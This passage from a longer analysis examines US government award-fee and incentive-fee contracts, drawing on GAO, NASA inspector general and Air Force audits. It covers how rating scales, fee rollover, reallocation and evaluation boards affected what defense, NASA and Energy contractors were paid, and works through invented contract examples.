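The criteria clearly had a large effect on what the agency paid, but it is much harder to tell whether they affected the work. The program was moving from paper designs to hardware, which proved more expensive than expected, so the contractor might have scored worse under the old plan too. The target may also have stopped working as an incentive quite early. In August 2002, officials postponed the first test against a real missile from late 2003 to February 2005, two months past the deadline for the demonstration. If that test was the demonstration on which the fee depended, the contractor knew two months after the plan changed that it could not earn the fee under the official schedule.

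Joint Strike Fighter program officials wrote formulas for software performance, combat capability and cost control, which came to govern about 30 percent of the fee pool. GAO reported in 2009 that the contractor then consistently scored lower in these areas than it had under the vaguer criteria, and that the program paid almost $29 million less in under two years. Looser scoring in the past is the most likely explanation, but the contractor's work could also have deteriorated. GAO did not report whether the contractor's scores on the other 70 percent of the pool fell as well, which would help separate the two explanations.

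On another missile-defense contract, stricter use of cost and schedule criteria kept the government from paying $39 million for events that did not happen on time. GAO estimated that clearer criteria would save more than $68 million across the 50 defense contracts it reviewed. These two programs appear to account for nearly all of that sum, so few of the other contracts can have saved much this way. The savings are only fees the government kept, and neither case shows that the aircraft or the missile defenses improved.

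The contract to develop Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a ground-based system for shooting down missiles, set aside $50 million for flight tests. The contractor would receive $25 million if one of the first two tests succeeded. If the missile missed its target, the contractor would owe the government a credit of $15 million.

If this is treated as a bet on a single test with a chance *p* of a hit, the contractor's expected gain in millions of dollars is 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 15, which is zero when *p* is 0.375. A contractor that thought its missil​e had less than a 37.5 percent chance of hitting would expect to lose money by flying it, so it would have good reason to fix the missile first. It would also have a reason to ask for a later date or an easier test.

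GAO described these terms in December 2005, before the first test, so its account doesn't show whether they worked. The terms also covered only a small part of the contractor's potential fee. Officials had discretion over a separate award-fee pool of more than $524 million in the same contract, and had already paid $275 million of it.

### What happens when contractors miss the target

An agency that withholds fee but still wants the product usually has to keep paying for the work. In 2004, GAO reported that the Airborne Laser program had a backlog of work from earlier years and could not complete its technology development within the contract's cost ceiling. The Defense Department raised the ceiling and extended the contract that May, seven months before the demonstration deadline. The contractor failed to earn $73.6 million in fee, which was less than 5 percent of the increase in the ceiling.

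The agency's director, Henry Obering, later acknowledged that costs had soared since 2001 but said that spending had stayed well within expected limits for the last several years (Space & Missile Defense Report, *GAO Says Airborne Laser Costs Up Markedly*, 2008). The department had reset those limits in 2004, which made them considerably easier to meet than the original ones.

Incentive-fee contracts give more evidence of what happens when an agency scores results. Of the 27 in the 2005 sample, 52 percent overran their targets. That rate isn't very informative by itself, because contractors would exceed about half of their targets even if agencies set every one at an honest middle estimate. The size of some failures is more troubling. An Army contract for anti-armor test hardware overran its $75 million target by $20 million, and a contract to supply 50 kits for Navy patrol aircraft ran out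 of money after 13.

Formulas matched payment to results better than judgment did, since missing a target usually reduced the fee automatically, but they seem to have done little to prevent misses. GAO found significant savings from an incentive fee on only one contract, for early production of the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 missile. Officials reduced costs on it by $42 million and credited a cost model that they had developed on the previous production contract. The formula thus worked on a product whose cost the government could already roughly estimate, which is not the kind of work award fees are meant for.

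Officials can also change the target in a formula. After the contractor on the Army's chemical-weapons contract missed its third milestone, the program moved that milestone back 14 months and offered another chance at 80 percent of the fee. Officials said this would restore the contractor's incentive, and they may have been right, since a contractor has nothing left to gain from a deadline it has already missed. But a contractor that expects a new deadline has less reason to meet the first one. On a Navy mine-detection program, officials dropped the delivery incentive because the government had caused delays.

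Even a criterion that names a result can be loosely defined. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that contractors delivered F-35s an average of 238 days late in 2024. The Defense Department had nevertheless paid hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives over several years, partly to encourage timely delivery. Lockheed Martin could collect on-time bonuses for aircraft up to two months late, according to Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Program Still Over-Promises, Under-Delivers, GAO Says* (2025). Defense One's *The jets were late. Lockheed got on-time bonuses anyway* (2025) reported that the aircraft also arrived without required upgrades. An agency that pays for timely delivery has to specify what counts as a delivered aircraft as well as what counts as on time.

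### Combining targets with judgment

Contracting officers and program managers at all five agencies in the 2009 audit told GAO that part of the fee should still depend on judgment. They wanted to reward contractors for spotting problems, responding to them and reducing risks, work that a final cost or delivery date may not show. They also thought award-fee contracts could benefit from objective targets, each worth a specific amount of fee. Officials at several agencies called this mix the preferred structure, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows it. Some added that the judged criteria also needed definitions and measurements.

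A mixture can also keep contractors from pursuing one result at the expense of the others. When a plan assigns explicit weights, NASA requires cost control to count for at least 25 percent, but it tells evaluators not to emphasize cost control so much that overall performance suffers significantly. The Space-Based Infrared System High program combined an award fee with separate fees for cost and for mission success. By 2005, its contractor had earned $3 million for mission success and could earn over $70 million during the life of the contract.

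In the invented contract, the agency could set aside $3 million of the $10 million pool until the software had run the satellites for six months without a serious failure. Officials would award the other $7 million by judgment, at up to $700,000 per period. If the firm scored 77 every time, it would receive these totals over five years:

| Plan | Software works in orbit | Software fails in orbit |
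|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | $7.7 million | $7.7 million |
| $3 million reserved for success in orbit | $8.39 million | $5.39 million |

Under the first plan, the firm earns the same fee whether or not the software works. The second plan makes success worth $3 million, while the regular evaluations still give officials some leverage during development. This plan also puts the firm's fee at risk from failures it did not cause, such as a faulty satellite that ruins the test of good software. Reserving more of the pool would strengthen the incentive but increase that risk. In 2009, agencies had no guidance on how to balance the two, and GAO recommended that they write some.

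## How a rating becomes a payment

After evaluators score the criteria, officials use a rating scale in the award-fee plan to convert the result into a payment. In the invented satellite-software contract, each point is worth 1 percent of the available fee. Many plans instead use adjectives, such as "good" or "satisfactory", and tie each one to a range of percentages. Officials pick the adjective that fits the contractor's work and then a percentage within its range.

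A contractor's financial incentive to excel is the difference between what it would earn for excellent work and for adequate work. On a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays for most of the extra effort, but the firm still gives up other uses of its best people. Suppose the firm could turn adequate software into excellent software by moving its best engineers onto the job, but would lose $200,000 in profit elsewhere. The move would make sense if excellent work earned $500,000 more than adequate work, but not if it earned $90,000 more. Federal agencies have used scales with both gaps.

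### Three standard scales

The Defense Department recommended a standard scale in 2007, and NASA had one in its award-fee guide. GAO described both in 2009. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) now has a scale for all agencies in *16.401 General* (2026). The percentages below are shares of the fee available in one evaluation period.

| Defense, 2007 | NASA, as of 2009 | FAR, current text |
|---|---|---|
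| Outstanding: 90–100% | Excellent: 91–100% | Excellent: 91–100% |
| Excellent: 75–90% | Very good: 81–90% | Very good: 76–90% |
| Good: 50–75% | Good: 71–80% | Good: 51–75% |
| Satisfactory: up to 50% | Satisfactory: 61–70% | Satisfactory: up to 50% |
| Unsatisfactory: 0% | Poor or unsatisfactory: 0% | Unsatisfactory: 0% |

The Defense and FAR percentages are nearly identical, but the ratings mean different things. Under Defense's scale, a contractor was "outstanding" if it met the contract's basic requirements and at least 90 percent of the criteria in the award-fee plan. Under the FAR, a contractor has to exceed almost all of the significant criteria to be "excellent", many of them to be "very good", and some of them to be "good". A contractor that met every criterion and exceeded none could therefore earn the whole fee under Defense's scale but no more than half under the FAR's.

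The FAR's scale can be strict or lenient in practice, depending on the criteria. An agency can set a standard so low that any competent firm will exceed it. Other criteria are hard to exceed because they are pass-or-fail, such as whether a missile hits its target.

NASA's guide was inconsistent about how to rate ordinary work. It defined "satisfactory" as meeting or slightly exceeding minimum acceptable standards, which earned 61 to 70 percent, but it also said that a contractor that satisfactorily met its commitments would generally be rated "good", which earned 71 to 80 percent. NASA has since adopted the FAR's ratings and percentages and pairs them with point scores. Under its rule *1816.405-275 Award fee evaluation rating*, satisfactory work scores exactly 50 and anything lower earns no fee.

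On all three scales, the available fee drops sharply to zero below a minimum score. If $1 million is available, a NASA contractor with 50 points can now receive up to $500,000, while one with 49 receives nothing. Above 50, each point is worth roughly $10,000. The old NASA scale had an even larger drop, from $610,000 to zero. A contractor near the minimum has a strong reason to stay above it, but one that can no longer reach it has no fee left to protect in that period.

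The choice of scale would have made a large difference to the invented firm, which scored 77 despite being late and over budget. Under the FAR, officials would first have to decide whether the firm had met its cost, schedule and technical requirements "in the aggregate". If they thought the good software outweighed the delay and the overrun, they could rate the work satisfactory, or even good, with a fee of up to $750,000, if the software had exceeded its technical criterion. If they thought the delay and the overrun mattered more, they would pay nothing. The regulation leaves it to each award-fee plan to explain how officials should decide.

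### What adequate work could earn

The scales used by individual agencies and contracts varied much more than the standard ones. In its 2009 audit, GAO found a Medicare services contract that paid no award fee for satisfactory work, while the Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees national laboratories, paid 91 percent of the fee to a contractor that met expectations. The table applies these and other scales to one $1 million period of the invented contract, assuming the firm receives the most its rating allows.

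| Scale | Work treated as adequate | Fee for adequate work | Left to reward better work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare services contract | Satisfactory | Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Animal-care contract | Satisfactory | $350,000 | $650,000 |
| Defense Department, 2007 | Meets basic requirements | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| FAR, current text | Meets overall requirements | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| NASA, as of 2009 | Meets or slightly exceeds minimum standards | $700,000 | $300,000 |
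| Medicare claims contract | Meets contract requirements | $790,000 | $210,000 |
| Missile Defense Agency contract | Meets most requirements | $840,000 | $160,000 |
| Office of Science | Meets expectations | $910,000 | $90,000 |

The firm that would lose $200,000 elsewhere by reassigning its engineers would reassign them under the first six scales, though only barely under the sixth, but not under the last two. The animal-care contract, for facilities at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, gave a contractor about seven times as much financial incentive to excel as the Office of Science did.

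The comparison is rough because the agencies defined satisfactory work differently. The Missile Defense Agency defined it as meeting most of the contract's requirements, so the remaining 16 percent of its fee had to cover both meeting the rest of the requirements and exceeding them. The agency signed this contract in December 2007, several months after its parent, the Defense Department, advised paying no more than half of the fee for satisfactory work.

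Contracting officers at the Office of Science interpreted the rating scale differently. In 2007, the office had replaced adjectives with letter grades and numerical scores without explaining which grade corresponded to satisfactory work. Some officers told GAO that a contractor performing satisfactorily would meet their expectations, while others expected exceptional performance. Paying 91 percent of the fee to a contractor that met expectations could be reasonable if the officer's expectations were very high, but if they were ordinary, the contractor would receive nearly the whole fee for ordinary work.

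Differences like these make payment figures from different agencies hard to compare. A payment of 91 percent meant "outstanding" work on Defense's scale and "excellent" work on NASA's, but at the Office of Science it meant only that the contractor had met expectations. The Energy Department's median payment was 91 percent. GAO took this as a sign that the department was satisfied with its contractors, which is probably right, but the department could be satisfied with work it didn't consider excellent.

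The same rating could also earn different shares of the available fee within one department. In the 2005 audit, GAO found 53 defense contracts that paid some fee for work rated "acceptable, average, expected, good, or satisfactory", using 40 different percentage ranges. Award-fee plans at the Department of Health and Human Services allowed anywhere from 35 to 80 percent for satisfactory work. GAO estimated from officials' questionnaire answers that 95 percent of defense award-fee contracts described their ratings in enough detail to tell them apart, so each plan may well have been clear to the people using it. But someone comparing two "satisfactory" contractors could not assume that they had done similar work or earned similar fees.

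A wide gap between adequate and excellent work also gives a contractor little incentive if evaluators rate nearly everyone excellent.

### Fee for work that fell short

Some scales let contractors earn a large part of the fee for inadequate work. At the Office of Science, a contractor could receive up to 84 percent of the fee for performance that the scale defined as not meeting expectations. With $1 million available for the period, narrowly missing expectations would have cost the invented firm only $70,000. It would still have earned $840,000, far more than the $500,000 maximum for satisfactory work on Defense's scale.

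Under the office's guidance, contractors received a C if their failure to meet a number of expectations, or other deficiencies, could harm the laboratory and its mission. They could still earn up to 38 percent of the fee. The National Nuclear Security Administration, another part of the Energy Department, used an evaluation method that allowed no award fee for unsatisfactory work.

The Department of Health and Human Services had similar provisions on two contracts. One paid for maintaining a system that processes Medicare claims, and scored the contractor from 0 to 100:

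| Rating on the Medicare claims contract | Share of fee |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 70–79% |
| Marginal | 50–69% |
| Unsatisfactory | Up to 49% |

GAO calculated that this contractor could earn up to $1.8 million for satisfactory work over the life of the contract. That implies a fee pool of about $2.3 million, so the contractor could have earned up to about $1.1 million even if its work was unsatisfactory throughout. The other contract, for operations and technical support at the National Cancer Institute, allowed up to 59 percent of the fee for work that failed to meet customers' requirements and up to 79 percent for work that did not fully meet them.

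These figures are the maximums the scales allowed, and GAO did not report that either department had paid them for poor work. The median payment at Health and Human Services was 95 percent, so its evaluators must seldom have used the lowest ratings. The provisions may have cost little directly, but they reduced how much of its fee a contractor could lose for poor work. On the Medicare claims contract, a contractor whose score fell from the highest satisfactory score to the highest unsatisfactory one would lose 30 percent of the fee, compared with 50 percent on Defense's scale.

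There is a reasonable case for paying part of the fee for work below the line. On a gradual scale, a contractor that is doing badly can still earn more by improving slightly, and evaluators can penalize a moderate failure without taking the whole fee. But a scale that paid 20 percent for work just below the line would have both benefits, so nothing close to 84 percent is needed.

A contractor that maintained aircraft for Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, switched to a more expensive method of disposing of hazardous waste without telling the government. It did so to reduce what it saw as risks to itself. The evaluators called its approach "egregious" and questioned whether it had used taxpayers' money for its own interests. They still gave it a score of 70, the lowest that earned any fee, because they thought that removing the fee entirely for poor communication would ignore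 the contractor's performance in other areas.

GAO presented the case as a failure to follow the rating scale. The evaluators' decision had some justification, since the contractor was also supposed to keep aircraft flying and a score below 70 would have earned it no fee. Their reasoning resembles the FAR's test of whether performance was satisfactory in the aggregate, so a similar contractor might still earn some fee today. In two later periods, the evaluators rated the contractor's performance marginal because it had not addressed the problems they had identified, and it received no award fee for either.

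### The dispute over satisfactory work

In 2005, GAO and the Defense Department disagreed mainly about what a contractor should earn for doing exactly what its contract requires. That question is harder to settle than whether to pay 84 percent of a fee for substandard work, which few people would defend.

In its letter to GAO, the department defended paying some award fee for satisfactory work. It argued that an agency that can't set objective targets might otherwise have to use a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, which pays the same fee for mediocre work as for excellent work. An award-fee contract that pays part of the fee for satisfactory work at least makes the rest depend on doing better. The department agreed that contractors should have to earn most of the fee through excellent performance.

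The department's case is stronger where the award fee is the contractor's only possible profit. GAO preferred to pay for satisfactory work with a base fee. It cited an Army handbook that described the base fee as payment for acceptable performance, meant to compensate the contractor for its risk, its investment and the nature of the work.

The two approaches create different incentives. Suppose the agency in the invented contract keeps the firm's maximum profit at $1 million per period but pays $300,000 of it as a base fee. Over ten periods, the base fee totals $3 million, or 3 percent of the contract's expected cost, which was the usual maximum base fee for defense contracts at the time.

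| Arrangement | Unsatisfactory work | Satisfactory work | Best possible work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No base fee, with half of the award fee for satisfactory work | Nothing | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $300,000 base fee, with no award fee for satisfactory work | $300,000 | $300,000 | $1 million |

With the base fee, the firm gains $700,000 rather than $500,000 by moving from satisfactory to excellent work. But it receives the base fee regardless of performance, so it loses no profit by falling from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. GAO's approach therefore suits an agency that worries more about mediocre work than about failure, or one that trusts the contractor to avoid failure for the sake of its reputation.

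Federal bodies disagreed about base fees for years. In the early 1990s, NASA's inspector general listed base fees among the weaknesses in the agency's award-fee contracts. In 2007, the White House's Office of Management and Budget advised agencies to set a base fee above zero so that the award fee could reward above-average work. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule, *1516.405-271 Limitations*, closely matches GAO's original position. It allows a base fee of up to 3 percent of estimated cost, and an award fee only for performance that is better than satisfactory. The rule is compatible with the FAR's table, which caps the award fee for satisfactory work but sets no minimum.

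As a compromise, GAO also accepted that the Defense Department might want to pay some award fee for satisfactory work, especially on high-risk projects, but suggested limiting the share. The department's limit was 50 percent. For the invented firm, half of the fee would be a profit of 5 percent on expected costs, which is modest for a contractor that had done everything it promised.

The fairness argument does not apply to fixed-price contracts with an award fee, whose price already includes a normal profit for satisfactory work. Six of the eight such contracts in GAO's 2005 sample still paid at least half of the available award fee for satisfactory performance.

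## Second chances at unearned fee

Under rollover, officials move unearned fee into a later evaluation period instead of returning it to the program or the Treasury. The contractor can then try to earn the same money again, so a low rating costs it little.

Agencies also move fee to another period before the contractor has had a chance to earn it, which GAO calls reallocation. Suppose the government delivers test equipment so late that the firm in the invented satellite-software contract can't run a test in the fourth period. Officials might move $300,000 of that period's fee to the fifth period, when the test will take place. The firm still has one chance to earn the money, as it would have had without the delay. If it had run the test on time and failed, moving the $300,000 would be rollover.

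Reallocation can still favor a contractor. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Use of Award-Fee Contracts* (2013) describes a contract with Orbital Sciences for Glory, a research satellite. NASA had mistakenly set aside $900,000 of fee for periods after the launch, and it corrected the error by moving all of it to the last period before launch. That period then had $1,574,094 available, compared with no more than $576,682 in any of the 11 earlier periods. The inspector general calculated that Orbital received $63,680 more than it would have if NASA had spread the money over all 12 periods.

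### How much fee contractors could try for again

GAO estimated that 52 percent of defense award-fee contracts used rollover, though the true figure could be from 40 to 64 percent. On those contracts, officials rolled fee over in 42 percent of evaluation periods. In those periods, they moved an average of 86 percent of the unearned fee, and at least 99 percent about half the time.

Contractors got at least a second chance at an estimated $669 million in all. That is about a twelfth of the $8 billion the department paid in award fees, but it is large compared with the small amount officials withheld. GAO did not report how much of the $669 million contractors later earned, so the figure doesn't show what rollover cost the government.

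Suppose the hypothetical firm scores 60 for a half-year, leaving $400,000 of its $1 million fee unearned. The official rolls over 86 percent of that, or $344,000. If the firm earns 90 percent of the rolled-over amount in the next period, it recovers $309,600. Its final loss is $90,400, about the same as if it had scored 91 in the first place.

This can change the firm's decision. Suppose it could have raised its score from 60 to 100 by reassigning its best engineers, at a cost of $200,000 in profit elsewhere. Without rollover, the move would have earned it an extra $400,000. If it expects rollover on these terms, the move would earn it only $90,400 extra, which is less than the cost, so it leaves the engineers where they are.

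Some of the incentive moves to the next period, when the firm can earn $1,344,000 instead of $1 million. But if the firm expects another second chance, it has less reason to worry about losing the larger sum.

### The Joint Strike Fighter's reserve pool

The Joint Strike Fighter program, whose development costs had risen by 30 percent, rolled over all the unearned fee on its development contracts. The money went into a reserve pool, which officials used to reward work the award-fee plan did not cover. For example, they used it to encourage the contractor to track awards to small businesses and to communicate better with the program's partner countries. They also used the reserve to offer more money for controlling costs, which the plan already covered. Any reserve money the contractor failed to earn went back into the pool.

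A contractor could lose fee for poor cost control and recover it by communicating better with foreign governments. This makes it hard for contractors to tell how much fee a particular failure will cost them.

The reserve pool also explains the program's payment figure of 100 percent. GAO calculated the share of fee that each contract had paid as follows:

Share paid = fee paid to date ÷ (total fee pool − remaining fee pool)

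The remaining pool includes rolled-over fee that the contractor can still earn. In the invented contract, which has a total pool of $10 million, a score of 60 in the first period would produce these results:

| Treatment of the $400,000 unearned | Fee paid | Remaining pool | Total pool minus remaining pool | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rollover | $600,000 | $9,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 60% |
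| 86 percent rolled over | $600,000 | $9,344,000 | $656,000 | 91% |
| All rolled over | $600,000 | $9,400,000 | $600,000 | 100% |

With full rollover, the contractor can still earn any fee it was offered but didn't receive, so the denominator always equals the fee paid. A firm that scored 10 in every period would also come out at 100 percent. The Joint Strike Fighter's 100 percent therefore doesn't show how highly officials rated its contractors.

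The Defense Department objected that the program had no obligation to make any of the reserve pool available. This is a fair reason not to treat the money as already earned. If officials had closed the pool without paying it out, the contractors' share would have dropped below 100 percent. But officials had already used the pool to offer more fee, so the contractors had some reason to expect another offer.

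The formula does not explain the high payments across the department. For single evaluation periods, GAO counted fee as unearned if the contractor missed it in that period, even if officials offered it again later. The median share of available fee earned by that measure was 93 percent.

### Arguments for and against rollover

Defense officials told GAO that rollover helped them keep leverage over contractors. The Army hoped to do much the same on its chemical-weapons contract by offering most of the fee for the missed milestone a second time.

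The argument is strongest when much of the fee depends on one event, and weaker for ordinary half-yearly evaluations. The firm in the invented example can earn another $1 million in the next period whether or not officials roll over unearned fee, so officials already have leverage. Rollover adds to that leverage, but only by reducing what the firm had at stake in the previous period.

The aim of rescuing a failing contract also doesn't explain some uses of rollover. The Transportation Security Administration, the US agency that screens air passengers, gave one personnel-services contractor an above-average score and 86 percent of the available fee, then let it try for all of the remaining 14 percent in the next period. Under a plan that the Medicare agency used on several contracts, unearned fee went into a separate pool, and the fee-determining official could offer all of it again within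 the same contract year.

GAO argued that a second chance weakens the incentive in the original period. The Air Force, Army and Navy apparently agreed. In the three years before the 2005 audit, all three had issued guidance advising officials to use rollover rarely, because they were concerned it could compromise the integrity of the evaluations. Evaluators may also find it easier to give a low score if they know the contractor can win the money back. Ratings would then be more honest, but a low one would cost the contractor less.

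Contractors came to expect a second chance at fees they had not earned. In one period of an Air Force satellite contract, officials rated the work unsatisfactory and paid no award fee. The contractor wrote to ask them to add the lost $10 million to the next period's pool. They refused because the department had by then restricted such rollovers.

There is little direct evidence on whether rollover makes contractors perform worse. GAO tested for a statistical link between rollover and officials' reports that incentives had improved performance, but its report doesn't give the result. The case against rollover therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of how much unearned fee contractors can still earn later, which is fairly persuasive when officials routinely roll over nearly all of it.

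### Energy's partial second chances

The Department of Energy's *M&O Contractor Incentives* (2008), a guide for contracts to manage and operate the department's laboratories and other sites, allowed rollover but tried to limit its harm. A contractor could re-earn only part of the fee it had missed, however well it performed the second time, and how much depended on how close it had come to what it originally promised. The guide required that a contractor that missed a milestone by a year earn significantly less than one that missed it by a week.

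The guide set no percentages, so the table uses invented ones. In the example, a firm loses $400,000 in fees by missing a milestone, then earns 90 percent of whatever amount officials offer again.

| Delay | Share offered again | Amount recovered | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 75% | $270,000 | $130,000 |
| One year | 10% | $36,000 | $364,000 |

With rollover at a flat 86 percent, the firm would lose $90,400 in both cases. Under the scaled version, it has a strong reason to limit the delay even after missing the deadline. It also has some reason to meet the original date, because it can't recover the full fee.

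A senior procurement executive had to approve each use of rollover, and the request had to cover its costs and benefits. Before the contractor started the new work, officials had to set expectations demanding enough to make the extra fee fair to the department. These limits did not apply to the extent that the government had clearly caused the failure, so a contractor would not lose fee because, for example, test equipment arrived late.

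The amount offered again also depended on how much the Department of Energy still wanted the original work, which could work against the rest of the formula. A contractor that was very late on something indispensable could still hope for a generous second chance. This gives contractors more security on the projects where failure would hurt the department most, though it may be sensible for an agency that needs the work finished.

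### Fee that officials can take back

Rollover lets a contractor earn fee it lost in a bad evaluation. Some contracts also let the government take back fee it awarded in a good evaluation, through clauses such as the intercontinental ballistic missile program's provision for defects and overruns discovered later.

Such a clause helps most when evaluators can't yet see how good the work is. The invented firm might score 95 for software that passes every test on the ground, only for the software to fail in orbit two years later. Under an ordinary plan, the firm would keep the $950,000. If officials could recover the money, the firm would have a financial reason to look for hidden faults before launch. GAO did not report whether the missile program ever used its clause.

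The Energy Department could reduce fee that contractors had already earned, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The size of the cut depended on the severity of the performance failure, and the contracting officer had to consider the contractor's overall performance and any mitigating factors. If the invented firm had earned $770,000, the rule would have allowed these reductions:

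| Performance failure | Reduction in earned fee | Loss from $770,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree, the most serious | 26–100% | $200,200 to $770,000 |
| Second degree | 11–25% | $84,700 to $192,500 |
| Third degree | Up to 10% | Up to $77,000 |

NASA went further and made all fee on hardware and other finished products provisional until the final evaluation. Under a clause it adopted in October 1996, officials apply the final score to the whole fee pool, including any fee that evaluators denied the contractor earlier.

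### How NASA's system worked in practice

The NASA Office of Inspector General examined a random sample of 45 of NASA's 186 award-fee contracts with spending commitments in fiscal years 2009 to 2011. It found that contracting officers had miscalculated payments on 26 of the 45.

NASA's rules for payments before the final evaluation were complicated. After each period of a hardware contract, the contractor could receive the amount its score had earned, up to 80 percent of that period's fee. With $1 million available, a contractor could receive $770,000 for a score of 77 but only $800,000 for a score of 93. NASA could also pay some of the fee before the period ended, using different formulas for hardware and services. When the auditors asked a procurement official at headquarters to explain one of these formulas, the official applied it incorrectly.

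Because of the errors, NASA paid contractors $66.4 million more in these early payments than the rules permitted. Of that, $8.7 million came from the contract for the Space Shuttle's main engines, where the contracting officer ignored the 80 percent limit. According to The Washington Times (2013), NASA protested that the audit wrongly suggested it had overpaid contractors by $66.4 million. The inspector general acknowledged that NASA could correct the payments before the contracts ended. The errors therefore mostly show that NASA had trouble running its own system, and much of the money may have been due to the contractors later.

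The dispute over second chances was more fundamental. Only three hardware contracts in the sample had reached a final evaluation, and on one of them NASA paid Aerojet $835,470 that evaluators had previously withheld. Aerojet was building an instrument to measure atmospheric temperature and moisture for weather forecasts.

Aerojet's interim evaluations cited significant cost growth, management deficiencies and missed milestones. Its average score was 84, and it had earned $5.33 million in fees, or 82 percent of the $6.49 million pool. In May 2012, after the instrument had worked flawlessly in orbit for several months, NASA gave Aerojet a final score of 95 and a total fee of $6.16 million.

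The evaluators' explanation was that Aerojet had replaced its management team and turned the project around. They raised its program management score from 40 in the fourth period to 96 in the final evaluation, and its schedule management score from 64 to 94. Aerojet had earned some credit for its recovery, but a good instrument does not undo earlier delays or recover the money they cost, and it is hard to see why the final schedule score should be almost perfect.

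NASA had already softened Aerojet's evaluations in another way. After a period with no fee, Aerojet was heading for a second unsatisfactory rating in a row. NASA postponed the evaluation and combined that half-year with the next one. Aerojet then scored 86.5 for the whole year and received $647,466, half of which the inspector general considered an overpayment. NASA also combined two periods on the Glory satellite contract. Orbital scored 62, one point above the minimum for earning any fee, and the auditors questioned $353,130 of its payment.

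Combining evaluation periods has much the same effect as rollover, but officials never have to declare any fee unearned. Officials can therefore easily avoid a ban on rollover if they can postpone an evaluation they expect to go badly.

### NASA's objections

The Federal Acquisition Regulation has prohibited rollover since October 2009, and the NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that NASA's clause circumvented the ban. NASA replied that contractors on hardware contracts earn no fee until the final evaluation, so there was no "unearned" fee to roll over. It said interim evaluations only gave the contractor feedback and a provisional payment.

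The auditors answered that NASA had described interim fees as "earned" in its contracts and letters. They also pointed out that NASA had helped defend the ban in 2010, as part of the council that writes defense acquisition rules. The council had argued that a contractor able to recover lost fee would have less incentive to perform consistently.

NASA also cited a March 2013 GAO review that found no rollover in NASA contracts. According to the inspector general, GAO's staff said they had only checked seven contracts for an explicit rollover clause. None of the seven was complete, and all appeared to be for services.

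NASA's reading of "earned" is defensible, since a payment the agency can take back is not final. But the contractor's incentives depend on what it expects to receive at the end, whatever the contract calls the earlier payments. If the contractor can recover fee it lost because of delays by delivering a successful product, it has little financial reason to avoid delays.

The inspector general suggested three changes. NASA could permanently withhold any fee a contractor failed to earn in interim evaluations, use the final evaluation only to reduce fees after a catastrophic failure, or reserve a fixed share of the pool for the final evaluation. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Award-Fee Contracts* (2011) had taken the last approach, reserving 40 percent of the pool. It also ended the practice of paying fees before officials had evaluated the period's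 work.

The table shows the invented contract under NASA's system and two of the alternatives. In each case, the firm scores 80 in every interim evaluation, then 95 in the final evaluation if the software works in orbit or zero if it fails.

| System | Total fee if the software works | Total fee if it fails | Gain from scoring 90 instead of 80 in interim evaluations, if the software works |
|---|---|---|---|
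| NASA's clause | $9.5 million | Zero | Nothing |
| Final evaluation can only reduce the fee | $8 million | As little as zero | $1 million |
| 40 percent reserved for the final evaluation | $8.6 million | $4.8 million | $600,000 |

NASA's clause gives the firm the strongest reason to deliver working software, but its interim scores don't directly affect the total fee. Reserving 40 percent rewards good work throughout the contract but lets the firm keep almost half the pool even if the software fails. Using the final evaluation only to reduce the fee seems to combine the advantages of both, since the firm can lose the entire fee if the software fails and can't recover fee it lost earlier.

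NASA rejected that option because it would effectively make interim evaluations final and reduce the importance of a good end product. The objection has some merit, since under a system that only allows reductions, the firm would earn the same $8 million whether its software barely worked or worked superbly. But the interim evaluations could account for some of that difference, and the threat of losing the whole fee would still give the firm a strong reason to avoid failure.

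A contractor also needs to know how officials will decide the final score. Only one of the 22 hardware contracts that the inspector general checked had specific criteria for the final evaluation, and contractors said they did not know what the criteria were. NASA declined to issue new guidance, saying that existing rules already required officials to set out their criteria. If so, officials had not followed those rules on the other 21 contracts.

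## Why evaluators gave high ratings

Defense officials seem to have followed most of the procedures for evaluating contractors. In its 2005 audit, GAO used officials' questionnaire answers to estimate how often the main procedures were in place.

| Procedure | Share of defense award-fee contracts |
|---|---|
| Rating descriptions clear enough to tell ratings apart | 95% |
| Monitors responsible for specific areas of performance | 91% |
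| Training for board members | 88% |
| Board meetings held as planned | 86% |
| Training for monitors | 85% |

Officials on 94 percent of award-fee and incentive-fee contracts considered their guidance adequate. GAO concluded that poor administration did not seem to explain why the fees were ineffective.

The officials were describing their own contracts, however, and their procedures may not have worked well. Air Force auditors who examined contract files found more problems, according to *Analysis of Air Force Award Fee and Award Term Contract Implementation* (Snyder, 2001). In a 1991 audit of 17 contracts at Air Force bases, they judged the evaluations ineffective on 15. The Air Force had paid fees on 11 of the contracts without adequate evidence that the contractors had earned them. One janitorial contractor received a fee for cleaning buildings its contract didn't cover. An audit in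 2000 found that five of ten locations still lacked adequate records to support their fee decisions.

Poor training and records can't easily explain why ratings were so high. Evaluators' mistakes should have made ratings too low about as often as too high, unless something else pushed the ratings in one direction.

### Boards that judged their own programs

On major weapons programs, most board members came from the program office, so a low score for the contractor could reflect badly on the people supervising it.

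Snyder also summarizes an audit of the Titan IV rocket program, whose production contract had an $85 million award-fee pool. Between January 1990 and January 1995, costs rose significantly, mainly because of a subcontractor's overruns on the solid rocket motors, and parts of the program fell two to five years behind. The auditors thought the work was marginal at best, but the award-fee board recommended higher ratings for management and schedule than it had in earlier reviews.

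They blamed poorly trained monitors, ambiguous criteria and the board's habit of giving technical performance more weight than the award-fee plan allowed. That habit is what one would expect from an office that cares most about getting a working rocket, and it doesn't show that board members were protecting their careers. GAO similarly observed that the department's customers tolerated overruns and delays to get high-performance weapons.

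The 1991 audit found four cases of potential conflicts of interest among monitors, including some who worked part-time for the contractor they were evaluating. In 12 cases, the evaluation team included nobody from the organizations the contractor served.

The fee-determining official is supposed to be a check from outside the program, but is sometimes more generous than the board. In at least two cases in the 2000 audit, the official raised the fee well above the board's recommendation without explaining why. An official also overruled a board at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant. None of these audits compared program-office boards with independent ones, so it's unclear how much of the leniency came from who sat on the board.

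### Starting from the full fee

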